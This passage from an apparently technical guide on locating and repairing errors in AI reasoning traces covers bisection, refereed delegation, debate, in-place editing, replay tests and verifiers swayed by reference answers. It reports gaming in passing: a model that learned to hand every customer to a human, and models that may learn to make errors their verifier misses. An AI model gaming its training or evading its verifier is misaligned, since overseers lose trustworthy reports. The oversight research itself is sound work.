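Bisecting a solution of average length, which has 16 pieces, takes four cuts and 32 continuations, while testing every piece would take 128 continuations. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from testing every step, a 75-fold difference. Bisection explains only about a factor of four at this length. Much of the rest probably comes from storing the continuations and reusing them in later searches.

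The method assumes that a model never reaches the right answer from a faulty beginning and always reaches it at least once from a sound one, but neither is guaranteed. Recoveries can hide a mistake, as in Math-Shepherd's labels. If the model recovers from a mistake one time in five, at least one of the eight continuations will succeed 83% of the time. If the model solves a hard problem from a sound beginning only one time in ten, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the program will look for an error where there is none. Luo and colleagues left out questions that were too easy or too hard for the model in order to make both cases less common.

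The program therefore finds roughly the point after which the model stops recovering, which may come later than the first false step. This can help with repair, because the model has already reached the right answer from just before that point. The labels were also good enough to train process reward models. When these models weighted a vote among 64 answers from Gemini Pro, the vote was right on 69.4% of 500 competition problems after training on OmegaPRM's labels and on 67.6% after training on human labels. An unweighted vote was right on 67.2%.

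*MM-PRM* (2025) extends the idea to mathematics problems that include images, and *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) makes the search adaptive. But methods that test a step by continuing from it still need the right answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that this restricts them to training, and that a single training example can take up to 20 million tokens and cost hundreds of dollars. An overseer could use such a method to help label the trial traces, or on programming tasks where tests replace the answer key. On ordinary work with no key, the program cannot tell which continuations succeeded.

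### Comparing two versions of the work

Bisecting a single trace requires a judgement at every checkpoint. If two parties have done the same work separately, a program can compare their versions to find the first step where they differ, and the overseer has to judge only that step.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, developed this idea, refereed delegation, for a client who rents computers that he doesn't trust. Two servers run the same program on the same input. If their outputs differ, there must be a step that both servers began in the same state and ended in different ones. A referee, who can be the client, finds it by bisection:

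1. Each server sends a hash of its state at the midpoint. A hash is a short fingerprint of the data, and a server can't in practice find different data with the same one.
2. If the two hashes match, the servers diverged later. If they differ, the servers diverged earlier.
3. The referee repeats this until one step remains.
4. The referee runs that step himself and sees which server got it wrong.

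For a program of 64 steps, this takes six hash comparisons and one judgement. A referee who is right 90% of the time therefore settles the dispute correctly 90% of the time, compared with 53% for an equally accurate verifier who bisects a single trace.

The protocol guarantees the right output as long as one server is honest. It fails when both servers return the same wrong output, because no dispute arises. With more than two servers, as *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains, each round of bisection removes at least one, until all that remain agree. But if every server is dishonest, the referee will still accept a wrong output. To discourage servers from conspiring, *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes a large payment to any conspirator that reports the truth.

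The servers must also be able to reproduce each other's work exactly. This was a problem for Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) in *Verde*, which adapted the method to training neural networks. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two honest machines that add the same figures in a different order can get slightly different totals and appear to disagree. The researchers wrote software that always adds the numbers in the same order, which made training and running a small Llama model about 60% slower. They also dropped bisection at the first stage, which had fewer than 100 checkpoints, because the servers could send all their hashes at once more quickly than they could exchange messages over several rounds.

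Most traces can't be compared exactly, because two models that solve the same problem seldom write the same steps. The first difference between their traces is usually one of wording or method. An overseer can approximate an exact comparison by asking both models to report the same intermediate results. If two purchasing agents both calculate a floor of 24 m² and an order of 26.4 m², but one orders 17 boxes of tiles and the other 18, a person only has to check how they got from the area to the number of boxes. But if both agents copied the same wrong box size from the supplier's page, their results would match and the comparison would miss the error.

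### Debate

Debate applies the same narrowing to arguments that a person has to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue against each other before a human judge, with each rewarded only for winning. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a model, Alice, claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers 11 up to 32 and 8 above it. Her opponent, Bob, disputes the upper half, which has only 7. Alice then divides that half the same way, and Bob again picks the part where her count is wrong. The dispute narrows to the numbers from 49 to 64, then 49 to 56, 49 to 52, 49 and 50, and finally 49 alone. The judge has to check only that Alice's figures add up at each stage and that 49 is 7 × 7.

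Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge with limited time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check. The researchers present this as an analogy, not a prediction about real models. They say the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and that only experiments can show where this is true. In their small experiment, two programs competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

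In the original theory of debate, the honest debater might need exponentially long to make its case. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out the whole trace, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater, which makes it harder for a debater to change its story. The honest side's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the trace, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant.

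This is very close to oversight by location, because Bob only gives the number of a step. He wins the debate by naming any step that doesn't follow, so he doesn't have to find the first false one. If he raises a false alarm, the overseer uses one check and Alice wins.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge has to read. If Alice's work consists of *s* elementary operations, each combining two bits into one, the judge needs at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. The first log₂ *s* bits give the address of the disputed operation, and the other three are its two inputs and Alice's result. A million operations therefore require at most 23 bits, and a trillion at most 43. Because people read sentences rather than bits, these figures show how slowly the judge's work grows but not how long it would take a person. The paper lists as an open question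 whether debates between real language models would follow this pattern.

Human judgement also varies from person to person, and the 2023 paper has a separate protocol for that. In one of its examples, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. She has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw exists, such as three in four. If Bob objects, human raters judge whether the flaw exists, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

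For this version, the number of human judgements still does not depend directly on the length of the trace, but it can be very large. It grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much a small change in people's judgements can change the final result. Even with *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgements on the disputed step, because together they must reveal a discrepancy as small as one in 600. About 100 raters could estimate the share to within ten percentage points, but Alice could then bias many of her estimates slightly without being caught. In the worst case, *K* grows as fast as the length of the trace, and the protocol saves no human effort.

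The protocols also rest on assumptions that an overseer would have to test:

- One debater must be honest and able to find a false step in the other's work. Debate moves the job of localization from the judge to the opponent, so it fails if the opponent can't do it.
- The debaters must be able to predict human judgements very accurately.
- A person who read the whole trace with enough care must be able to tell whether it was right.
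- The judge must not be systematically wrong about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if some kinds of question reliably mislead people.

A dishonest debater may also be able to build an argument whose flaw is very hard to find. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes this limitation and studies protocols in which the judge questions a single model, so the result no longer depends on an honest opponent.

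### Dividing the human effort

An overseer can narrow a disagreement to specific steps, as debate does, without training debaters. When two verifiers disagree about a trace, a person can often start with the steps they flagged. If one verifier flags step 12 and the other finds no error, the person checks step 12. If one flags step 12 and the other flags step 40, the person checks step 12 first and moves on to step 40 only if step 12 is sound. Checking step 12 may require rereading the steps it relies on, but seldom the whole trace.

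Suppose each of the 1,000 traces in the example has 64 steps. Reading the 147 disputed traces in full would mean reading about 9,400 steps, while checking only the flagged step in each takes 147 checks. This shortcut misses some errors because a person who rejects a flag has shown only that one step is sound. If the verifier was right that the trace was faulty but wrong about where, the error goes undetected. The overseer should therefore have people read some of the traces with rejected flags in full.

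The audit has no such shortcut, because nobody has flagged a step in the traces that both verifiers passed. Reading 200 of them takes 12,800 step checks. Reading 50 takes only 3,200, but even if those 50 contain no errors, as many as 45 of the 779 passed traces could still be faulty. Most of the human reading will therefore go to traces that look sound, and an overseer who needs to save time should first stop reading disputed traces in full.

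## Returning the location and checking the repair

After a verifier flags a step, the overseer has to tell the model where it is and then decide whether to accept the model's repair. How the overseer passes on the location affects how often the repair succeeds and how much new text someone has to read afterwards.

### Backtracking, messages and edits

In the tile order, the purchasing agent wrongly rounded 17.6 boxes down to 17 in step 7. An overseer who knows that step 7 is wrong has three options:

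- Backtracking, the procedure Tyen and colleagues used, deletes steps 7 and 8. The agent continues from step 6 without seeing its old mistake.
- A message in the conversation tells the agent that step 7 is wrong. The old trace stays in view, and the agent usually writes the whole answer again.
- Editing in place replaces the faulty passage with a corrected one, such as "That makes 18 boxes", and deletes whatever depended on it. The agent continues from the edited text as if it had written it.

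*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared sending the model feedback messages with editing its response directly, over ten turns including the model's original answer. GPT-5-mini acted as the expert and had the right answers. It pointed out the earliest critical error and usually suggested a fix, without revealing the final answer. For the edits, it also found the faulty sentence, rewrote it and removed later text that might depend on it. In another condition, the model received the edited response as a new message, with the earlier conversation and its mistakes still in its context.

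The table shows the percentage of questions that two small models had answered correctly by the last turn. GPQA here means 126 graduate-level science questions, and MATH-hard means 500 difficult competition problems.

| Questions and model | Original answer | Messages | Edited response sent as a message | Editing in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
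| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

On GPQA, Qwen solved 58 questions with ordinary messages, 77 when it received the edited response as a message, and 87 with editing in place. So about two thirds of the gain came from putting the correction into the text, and the rest from removing the old version and having the model continue. On MATH-hard, sending the edited response as a message did no better than an ordinary message, so the whole gain came from having the model continue. These scores are cumulative, which apparently means that a question counts as solved once any turn reaches the right answer. An overseer without an answer key wouldn't know to stop at that turn.

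Choi and colleagues think messages work less well because mistaken text builds up in the conversation. They tested this on logic puzzles in which the model fills a grid from a set of clues, so a program can track every cell. With messages, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one turn to the next. But they corrected a shrinking share of the cells that the feedback named, and eventually fewer than 10% of the wrong cells it didn't name. When the researchers reran each turn without the earlier conversation, two of the three models were better at correcting unnamed cells.

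A shorter conversation isn't enough by itself, though. With a method that kept only the latest answer and the last three pieces of feedback, Qwen reached 77.4% on MATH-hard, well below its score with ordinary messages. The latest answer still contained the mistake, and the model still rewrote everything.

The advantage of editing was smaller in larger models. After five turns on MATH-hard, Gemma 3 27B reached 91.0% with messages and 92.4% with edits, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.6% with messages and 76.8% with edits. Gemma's gap was wider on GPQA, where it reached 51.6% with messages and 58.7% with edits.

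### Returning the location without a fix

In most of these results, the feedback included instructions for correcting the error as well as its location. Choi and colleagues also tested feedback that identified the faulty part without instructions for fixing it, which is closer to oversight by location. With this feedback, Qwen's GPQA score rose from 10.3% to only 15.9% with messages and 23.0% with editing.

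The loss is easier to see among the questions that the model first got wrong. With edits, Qwen then correctly answered 65% of those GPQA questions when the feedback suggested a fix, but only 14% when it didn't. On MATH-hard, Gemma correctly answered 76% with a suggested fix and 45% without one. The larger loss on GPQA would make sense if more of the science errors came from missing knowledge and more of the math errors came from slips. The lower figures may still overstate how much localization helps, because they come from nine rounds of feedback and the researchers didn't measure how many answers nine plain retries would have corrected.

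The choice of method therefore depends partly on what the verifier knows. A verifier who knows only the location can backtrack, but one who also knows the correction should edit it in. In a study by Choi and colleagues, 15 people improved a model's summaries of papers they knew well, both by editing and by sending messages to the model. They rated editing above messages on all five questions, with the largest difference in fatigue. After each message they had to reread a whole new draft, in which the model had sometimes undone corrections they had already accepted. But some found editing hard when they didn't know how to fix a sentence. They gave their highest ratings to a mode that let them choose either method for each correction.

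The choice also depends on the overseer's access to the model. Most commercial providers don't let a customer edit a model's response and have the model continue from partway through it. With their models, the overseer can start a new conversation that contains the task and the steps before the error, and ask for the remaining steps. This is close to backtracking, although the model receives its earlier work as a quotation.

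An overseer can delete too much of a trace or too little. Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated only 40.6% of GPT-5-mini's edits to Gemma's MATH-hard answers as fully appropriate. Another 33.4% applied only part of the feedback, and 18.2% deleted sound reasoning. In the logic puzzles, where later steps often don't depend on earlier ones, the most common fault was leaving in text that relied on the mistake. Deleting everything from the faulty step onward avoids this but may discard good work. Either way, the overseer should keep the original trace, because an edited one no longer records what the model did.

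### Whether the diagnosis made the difference

If the model succeeds after a correction, the verifier may have found the right step, or the model may have succeeded on a retry that had little to do with the diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, separate these possibilities for agents that handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock at a simulated online shop:

1. An agent fails a task, and a program establishes this by comparing the shop's final records with the required ones.
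2. Another model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run. It knows that the run failed but not why. It names one step and one action to replace the agent's own.
3. The program restores the shop to its exact state before that step and carries out the replacement action.
4. The same agent continues by itself. The program repeats this five times.
5. As a control, the program restores the same state, carries out the agent's original action, and lets the agent continue five more times.

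The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement action minus the success rate with the original one. In one run, the agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine diagnosers replaced the email at step 43. Seven of their versions led to success in all five continuations, compared with one in five for the original, so each scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five with the original refund, so it scored −60 points. Without the control, there would have been no way to tell that this change did harm rather than just failing to help.

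The main test used 62 failures on tasks that the agent had failed repeatedly. Grok 4.7 had the best score of 13 models, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this ranking isn't a sound basis for choosing a verifier. Five of the failures weren't repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis point out that some failures combine several independent mistakes, which a single action can't correct.

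The control has to start from the step the diagnoser chose. When the program restored a random step and repeated the agent's original action, the agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. At the steps Grok chose, the original action led to success only about 4.5% of the time. Repeating the original action at the decisive step probably repeats the mistake, whereas a random step often comes before the mistake and gives the agent another chance to avoid it. Grok's replacements led to success 55.8% of the time, so subtracting the random-step rate would have cut its score to about 28 points.

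These scores don't measure the value of a location by itself, because the diagnosers supplied the corrective action as well as the step. An overseer can separate the two by adding a condition in which the program restores the state before the chosen step and the agent picks its own next action. Suppose the agent succeeds 5% of the time after its original action, 25% after choosing again and 55% after taking the verifier's action. Returning to the right place then adds 20 percentage points, and the verifier's action adds another 30. If the agent did almost as well by choosing again as with the verifier's action, the verifier would need to return only the step number. The overseer shouldn't assume this will happen, because Liang and colleagues' web-search agents gained little from restarting at the chosen step without specific instructions.

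Scoring verifiers by replay also gives different results from scoring them by agreement with labels. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models chose. This was the highest rate of any diagnoser, but its repair score was only eighth best. One reason may be that a failure can have several good places to intervene. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a verifier can have it read the policy at step 5 or correct the payment at step 40. Both repairs are valid, but a set of labels may accept only one.

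An overseer can add this kind of test to the repair trial if a program can recognise success and restore the earlier state. Restoring a written trace only requires deleting text, but nobody can take back a real email, so agents need a simulated copy of their working environment. Stronger agents also take longer to test because their failures recur less often. Canale and Soulis had one of the stronger agents, Qwen 3.8 Flash, make 210 first attempts at 70 tasks. Only three failures recurred on repeated attempts, and the agent overcame each of them at least 60% of the time on replay, which left nothing to test.

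### Intervening while the agent works

An overseer may want to stop a wrong refund before it happens rather than diagnose the run afterwards. In a live version of the test, a supervising model followed each run step by step without knowing how it would end. Before each irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or substitute a different action, but it could intervene only once. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failing runs with 25 that would succeed.

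GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards and +30.6 when it intervened live, a difference of −14.5 points after rounding (95% interval −23 to −5). None of the other three models that did both jobs showed a significant difference, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored slightly higher live. The result is a reason to test a verifier in the role it will have, but it doesn't show that live intervention is harder for models in general.

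Sol intervened in every failing run, so its weakness was the timing and content of its interventions. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy document, instead of redoing the pending action. That share was 41 to 48% for the other four supervisors. After reading, the agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

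False alarms did little harm here. The supervisors interrupted between one and eight of the 25 successful runs, but the agent usually completed the task anyway. This may not hold elsewhere, because all the runs came from one simulated shop and a single small agent produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Why a second look can spoil good work

A model that reconsiders its work can introduce new errors, so checking a repair in ordinary use requires more than confirming that the old fault is gone.

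Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, measured how often this happens in research decisions. They collected 248 cases in which a senior researcher had overruled the plan of an AI agent running a project. Five models read the project record and chose between the agent's plan and the researcher's correction. The team then asked the models twice to reconsider, without saying whether they had been right or where an error might be. Each pair of plans was shown in both orders, which gave 2,480 choices at each stage.

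| Stage | Wrong choices corrected | Right choices spoiled | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | – | – | 39.2% |
| First review | 422 | 302 | 44.0% |
| Second review | 264 | 305 | 42.3% |

The first review corrected 28% of the wrong choices and spoiled 31% of the right ones. It still raised accuracy because there were more wrong choices than right ones. By the break-even formula, such a review helps only when accuracy is below about 47%. The second review corrected 19% and spoiled 28%, so its break-even point was about 40%, which accuracy had already passed.

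In one case, Claude Opus 5 found the correct repair and then abandoned it. A small language model had scored zero on several programming tests, and the research agent planned to switch to a larger one. The researcher's correction was to keep the small model and check the scoring program, which had failed to extract the answers. Claude Opus 5 first chose the larger model. On its first review, it recognised that it had trusted an unverified note in the project record, and it switched to the researcher's correction. On its second review, it switched back because it wrongly believed that another test with better scores had used the same grading procedure.

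Sun and colleagues mostly kept cases where the models' choices varied, so the models probably changed their answers more often than they would on ordinary work. The models also weren't told where an error was. The study is therefore better evidence about open-ended review than about oversight by location. It suggests that an overseer should send work back only with a particular fault to correct, and leave the steps before that fault unchanged.

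### What to check before accepting a repair

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of working acceptance checks for a food-delivery company's customer-service agent. After reviewers confirm that a conversation contains a failure, the system cuts the conversation at the agent's first wrong decision. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the smallest correction it can to that one decision.

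A program first confirms that the conversation before the decision is unchanged, that the correction alters only that decision, and that any tool call has a valid format. An independent verifier then asks five questions:

- Was this really the model's fault?
- Does the correction remove the problem that the reviewers found?
- Does it change only this decision and leave later events alone?
- Does it follow the company policy in force at the time?
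- Does it use the available tools and the required format correctly?

The system accepts a correction only if the answer to every question is yes. It also forbids corrections that use information the agent didn't yet have. In one example, a tool reported only that nobody had picked up an order, but the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction may remove the unsupported claim but not insert an order status that appeared later in the conversation.

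If the fault came from a tool or a written procedure, the system reports it to the people responsible for that component instead of asking the model to repair it. In the tile example, if the supplier's page listed the wrong box size, the overseer would have the page corrected.

Jiang and colleagues note that acceptance does not guarantee that a tool call will succeed or that the conversation will end well. Their system corrects one decision and writes nothing after it, whereas an overseer usually needs a finished answer. Suppose the purchasing agent changes step 7 to 18 boxes but still orders 17 in step 8. The located fault is fixed, but the order is still wrong. Or suppose the agent rewrites the whole trace and changes the area a box covers from 1.5 m² to 1.6 m². A verifier who checked only the rounding would accept an order of 17 boxes, because 26.4 ÷ 1.6 is 16.5, which the agent correctly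 rounds up to 17.

For a finished trace, the checks can run in this order:

1. A program confirms that every step before the restart is unchanged. This catches the altered box size immediately.
2. The verifier confirms that the new step corrects the fault instead of rewording it.
3. The verifier reads each later step as if it came from a new trace.
4. The verifier confirms that the final answer or action uses the corrected result.

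The overseer returns only a number for the location, but someone then has to read the steps rewritten from that point on, which takes most of the time. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere in a trace of 64 steps, backtracking replaces an average of 32.5 steps, so checking the repair takes about half as much reading as checking the whole trace. If the overseer sends a message instead and the agent rewrites all 64 steps, the verifier may have to read all of them again.

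### When to stop sending work back

When a trace is returned until it passes, the verdict becomes less trustworthy with each round. Suppose the verifier passes 92% of sound repairs and 25% of faulty ones, and half of the model's repairs are sound. Of the repairs that pass, 0.125 ÷ (0.125 + 0.46), or 21%, are faulty. The traces that the model can repair tend to pass early, so those that remain after several rounds are mostly ones it can't repair. If only 10% of the repairs to these traces are sound, 71% of the repairs that pass are faulty.

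An overseer should therefore fix a limit before the work starts. The repair trial can set it, provided that the overseer runs several rounds and records corrected and spoiled answers separately for each. Another round is worthwhile only if it corrects more answers than it spoils, and by enough to justify the extra checking. For work without such figures, a cautious rule would be:

- Allow one repair for each located fault, and two for the trace as a whole. A new error introduced by a repair counts towards the limit.
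- If the same step is still wrong after a repair, pass it to a person.
- Reopen a step that has already passed only when a verifier names a particular fault in it.
- Keep every version, so that a person can return to an earlier one.
- Record traces that reach the limit as unresolved. Otherwise someone may later assume that the last version passed.

The verifier that found the original error can check whether it is gone. When an error would have serious consequences, a different verifier should read the new steps, because the model may have replaced an error the first verifier could detect with one it can't. People should also read a random sample of accepted repairs, just as they audit traces that pass the first time.

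### When located errors become training data

An overseer who collects located errors may want to train the model on them so that it stops repeating them. Jiang and colleagues did this with their customer-service agent, a 31-billion-parameter model meant to replace GPT-5.4. As in Yu and Gorlla's training on financial problems, the model learned to match a frozen copy of itself that had extra information, here the diagnosis and the accepted correction.

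After five rounds of training, the share of test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Accuracy in a simulated customer-service test rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%. Inspectors used the same procedure to find failures for training and to measure the improvement, although on different conversations, so part of the fall could come from the model learning what the inspectors look for. User satisfaction, a more independent measure, went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it in the latest period.

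The form of training mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the corrections directly, its performance collapsed. When they trained it to prefer each correction to the original mistake, it learned to transfer customers to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that their pairs of research plans could be used for the same kind of preference training. An overseer who tried this with only 248 pairs would have reason to watch for a similar shortcut.

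False alarms also do more damage in training than in repair. When a verifier flags a sound trace during repair, the model wastes one attempt and may spoil one answer. If the same trace becomes training data, the model learns to avoid sound reasoning in later work. In the earlier example of 1,000 traces, 63% of those flagged by at least one of the two verifiers were sound, compared with 8% of those flagged by both. The larger group may be worth a person's attention, but it would make very poor training data. Jiang and colleagues train only on failures that independent reviewers have confirmed.

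They also limited repetition, because a few common situations produced many nearly identical mistakes. They usually kept no more than two examples of each kind of repeated request for a human and five of each kind of formulaic reassurance. Each example keeps the company policy that applied when the mistake occurred, so the model learns to follow the policy it receives instead of memorising an old one.

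Training makes the overseer's earlier measurements out of date. If a verifier finds three quarters of a model's errors and training removes exactly those kinds, the verifier will then find nothing, although a quarter of the original errors remain. A model trained repeatedly against one verifier may also learn to make errors that the verifier misses. The overseer should therefore keep some labelled traces out of training, have people search new work for errors the verifier didn't flag, and repeat the repair trial before relying on the retrained model. Jiang and colleagues keep their test cases separate from the training failures, and they deploy a new version only if it scores at least as well as the current one, holds up in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person approves it.

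## When the error is subtle

A verifier can locate the faulty step only in traces that it flags. If it flags 60% of faulty traces and identifies the right step in 70% of those, the overseer gets a correct location for 42% of all faulty traces and accepts the 40% that the verifier misses.

Errors are especially easy to miss when the final answer is right. One physics question that Yeadon and colleagues gave to three models asked whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player puts a mute on the bridge. One model answered "down", which is correct because the mute adds mass, but its argument was about amplitude, another quantity listed in the question.

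Of the 154 physics traces with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. The share was much higher, about half, on the hardest problems in *ProcessBench*. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of the right answers from three small models, but this range comes from an automated score and depends on the threshold the researchers chose. Sometimes the model may remember the answer and write steps that don't lead to it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) links sudden jumps to a right answer with this kind of recall, although the evidence is only correlational.

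### Checking reasoning with and without the answer

To find out whether knowing the right answer helps a verifier check the reasoning, Yeadon and colleagues had eight models check all 237 of their physics traces. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had an error and a wrong answer, and 24 had an error but a right answer. The verifiers ranged from Qwen3-32B, a small open model, to Claude Fable 5. Each reported whether the trace contained an error and, if so, the number of the first false step. They worked under four main conditions:

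- Blind: the verifier saw only the problem and the trace.
- Unverified answer: it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that this might be wrong.
- Certified answer: it saw the reference answer, described as known to be correct, with a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.
- Blind verdict first: it gave a blind verdict, then saw the certified answer and could revise.

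The researchers used separate measures for detection and localization. Recall is the share of faulty traces that the verifier flags, even if it names the wrong step. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound traces that the verifier passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Exact localization is the share of all 107 faulty traces in which the verifier names the right step. The table gives the averages for the eight verifiers.

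| Condition | Balanced accuracy | Exact localization |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 0.379 |
| Blind verdict first | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The certified answer raised balanced accuracy by 0.159, but this is weak evidence of better checking because a program could score higher without reading any reasoning. If it flagged every trace whose answer differs from the reference, it would pass all 130 sound traces and flag 83 of the 107 faulty ones, for a balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.776) ÷ 2 = 0.888. It would locate no errors and miss all 24 faulty traces with right answers.

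The verifiers' gains followed the same pattern. On traces with wrong answers, the certified answer raised recall by 0.299, from about 0.65 to 0.95. Qwen3-32B, which was close to guessing when blind, flagged 96% of these traces, almost as many as Fable 5. On the 24 faulty traces with right answers, average recall went from about 0.52 to 0.44. The 95% confidence interval for that change is −0.196 to +0.030, so recall may not have fallen, but there is no sign that it improved. The verifiers also passed more of the sound traces, as expected if they had become more inclined to accept any trace whose answer matched.

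Localization improved partly because the verifiers flagged more traces. With the certified answer, they missed 17% of the faulty traces, compared with 38% without it. Among the faulty traces they flagged, they named the right step about 45% of the time, compared with 42% without the answer. But the share of faulty traces they flagged after the first false step rose from 21% to 35%. They may have been working backwards from the wrong answer, though the experiment didn't test this. A late flag can be worse for repair than an early one, because cutting the trace there leaves the mistake in place.

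Verifiers located errors best when they gave a blind verdict before seeing the certified answer. Once they saw it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the faulty right-answer traces. Seeing a matching answer also made them withdraw a larger share of their flags than in a control where they reconsidered without it. The increase was 41 percentage points on sound traces, where withdrawing was correct, and 19 points on faulty right-answer traces, where it was wrong. An overseer should therefore keep the blind verdict even if the verifier later changes it.

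The choice of verifier mattered more than access to the answer. When blind, Fable 5 flagged 72.6% of the faulty traces and passed 96.1% of the sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.844. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97.2% of the faulty traces, but it also flagged 92% of the sound ones. When the verifiers saw one step at a time, with the later steps hidden, their average localization was 0.196, compared with 0.261 in the blind condition. An overseer who needs to stop errors as they happen should therefore expect worse localization than the blind results suggest.

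The 24 faulty traces with right answers are a small sample, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. The people and models who labelled the traces also had the reference answers, so they may have overlooked some subtle errors. The argument for the answer failed in only two of the 24. None of the models was trying to conceal a mistake.

### Swapping the reference answer

These results compare different traces, and the ones with right answers might just contain errors that are harder to see. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the eight verifiers, keeping each trace the same and changing only the answer described as known to be correct.

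Verifiers checked 82 traces with wrong answers after being given each trace's own answer as the correct one. The share they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. Even strong verifiers were affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these traces when given no answer but 19% when given the false one. In 177 cases, a verifier given no answer had identified the exact faulty step. The same verifier passed the trace in 2 of these cases when given the true answer, and in 98 when given the false one.

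For 50 sound reasoning traces, the verifier received as its reference a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. This raised the share of traces it flagged by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the verifier placed the supposed error at a step within the reasoning instead of at the final answer. An overseer who received one of these false alarms would see an objection to a particular step and might not suspect that the reference was wrong.

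This is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups because the reasoning stayed the same. Using a reference can still be rational, since an answer that matches a reliable reference is some evidence that the reasoning is sound. But the verifier's score then combines checking the reasoning with comparing answers, and an overseer needs the check of the reasoning to locate an error.

References are also wrong fairly often. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed, and corrected 14 of the 79 they kept. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that about 20% of the labels for individual reasoning steps in the PRM800K dataset are also wrong.

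Verifiers of other kinds of work also depend on the reference. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested how four models judge the values that agents pass to software tools. When the reference named a wrong value, the models accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. But *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes models that ignored a changed reference when it contradicted what they already believed. Verifiers may therefore rely on the reference most when they have no firm view of their own, which is likely with hard problems.

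Checking against a reference solution can also mislead, because a problem can usually be solved in several ways. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), for example, an AI check flagged 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and experts confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms, because the reference proof covered an extra case that the AI's proofs didn't need. The model then wrote new proofs in all 26 confirmed cases, and none of them received an error label, which is encouraging for leaving repair to the model.

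Withholding the reference doesn't fully solve the problem, because the trace's own conclusion can still sway the verifier. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, edited 720 correct solutions and gave them to three models to judge. When they changed one number in the middle of the reasoning, the models accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% before the change. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. Changing only the final answer made acceptance by the two larger models fall sharply, but it recovered somewhat when the same change was made throughout the reasoning, so that the wrong answer seemed to follow. The models may have treated the altered number as a harmless typing error, but that can't explain why they accepted solutions with a quarter of the reasoning missing.

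### Errors in advanced mathematics

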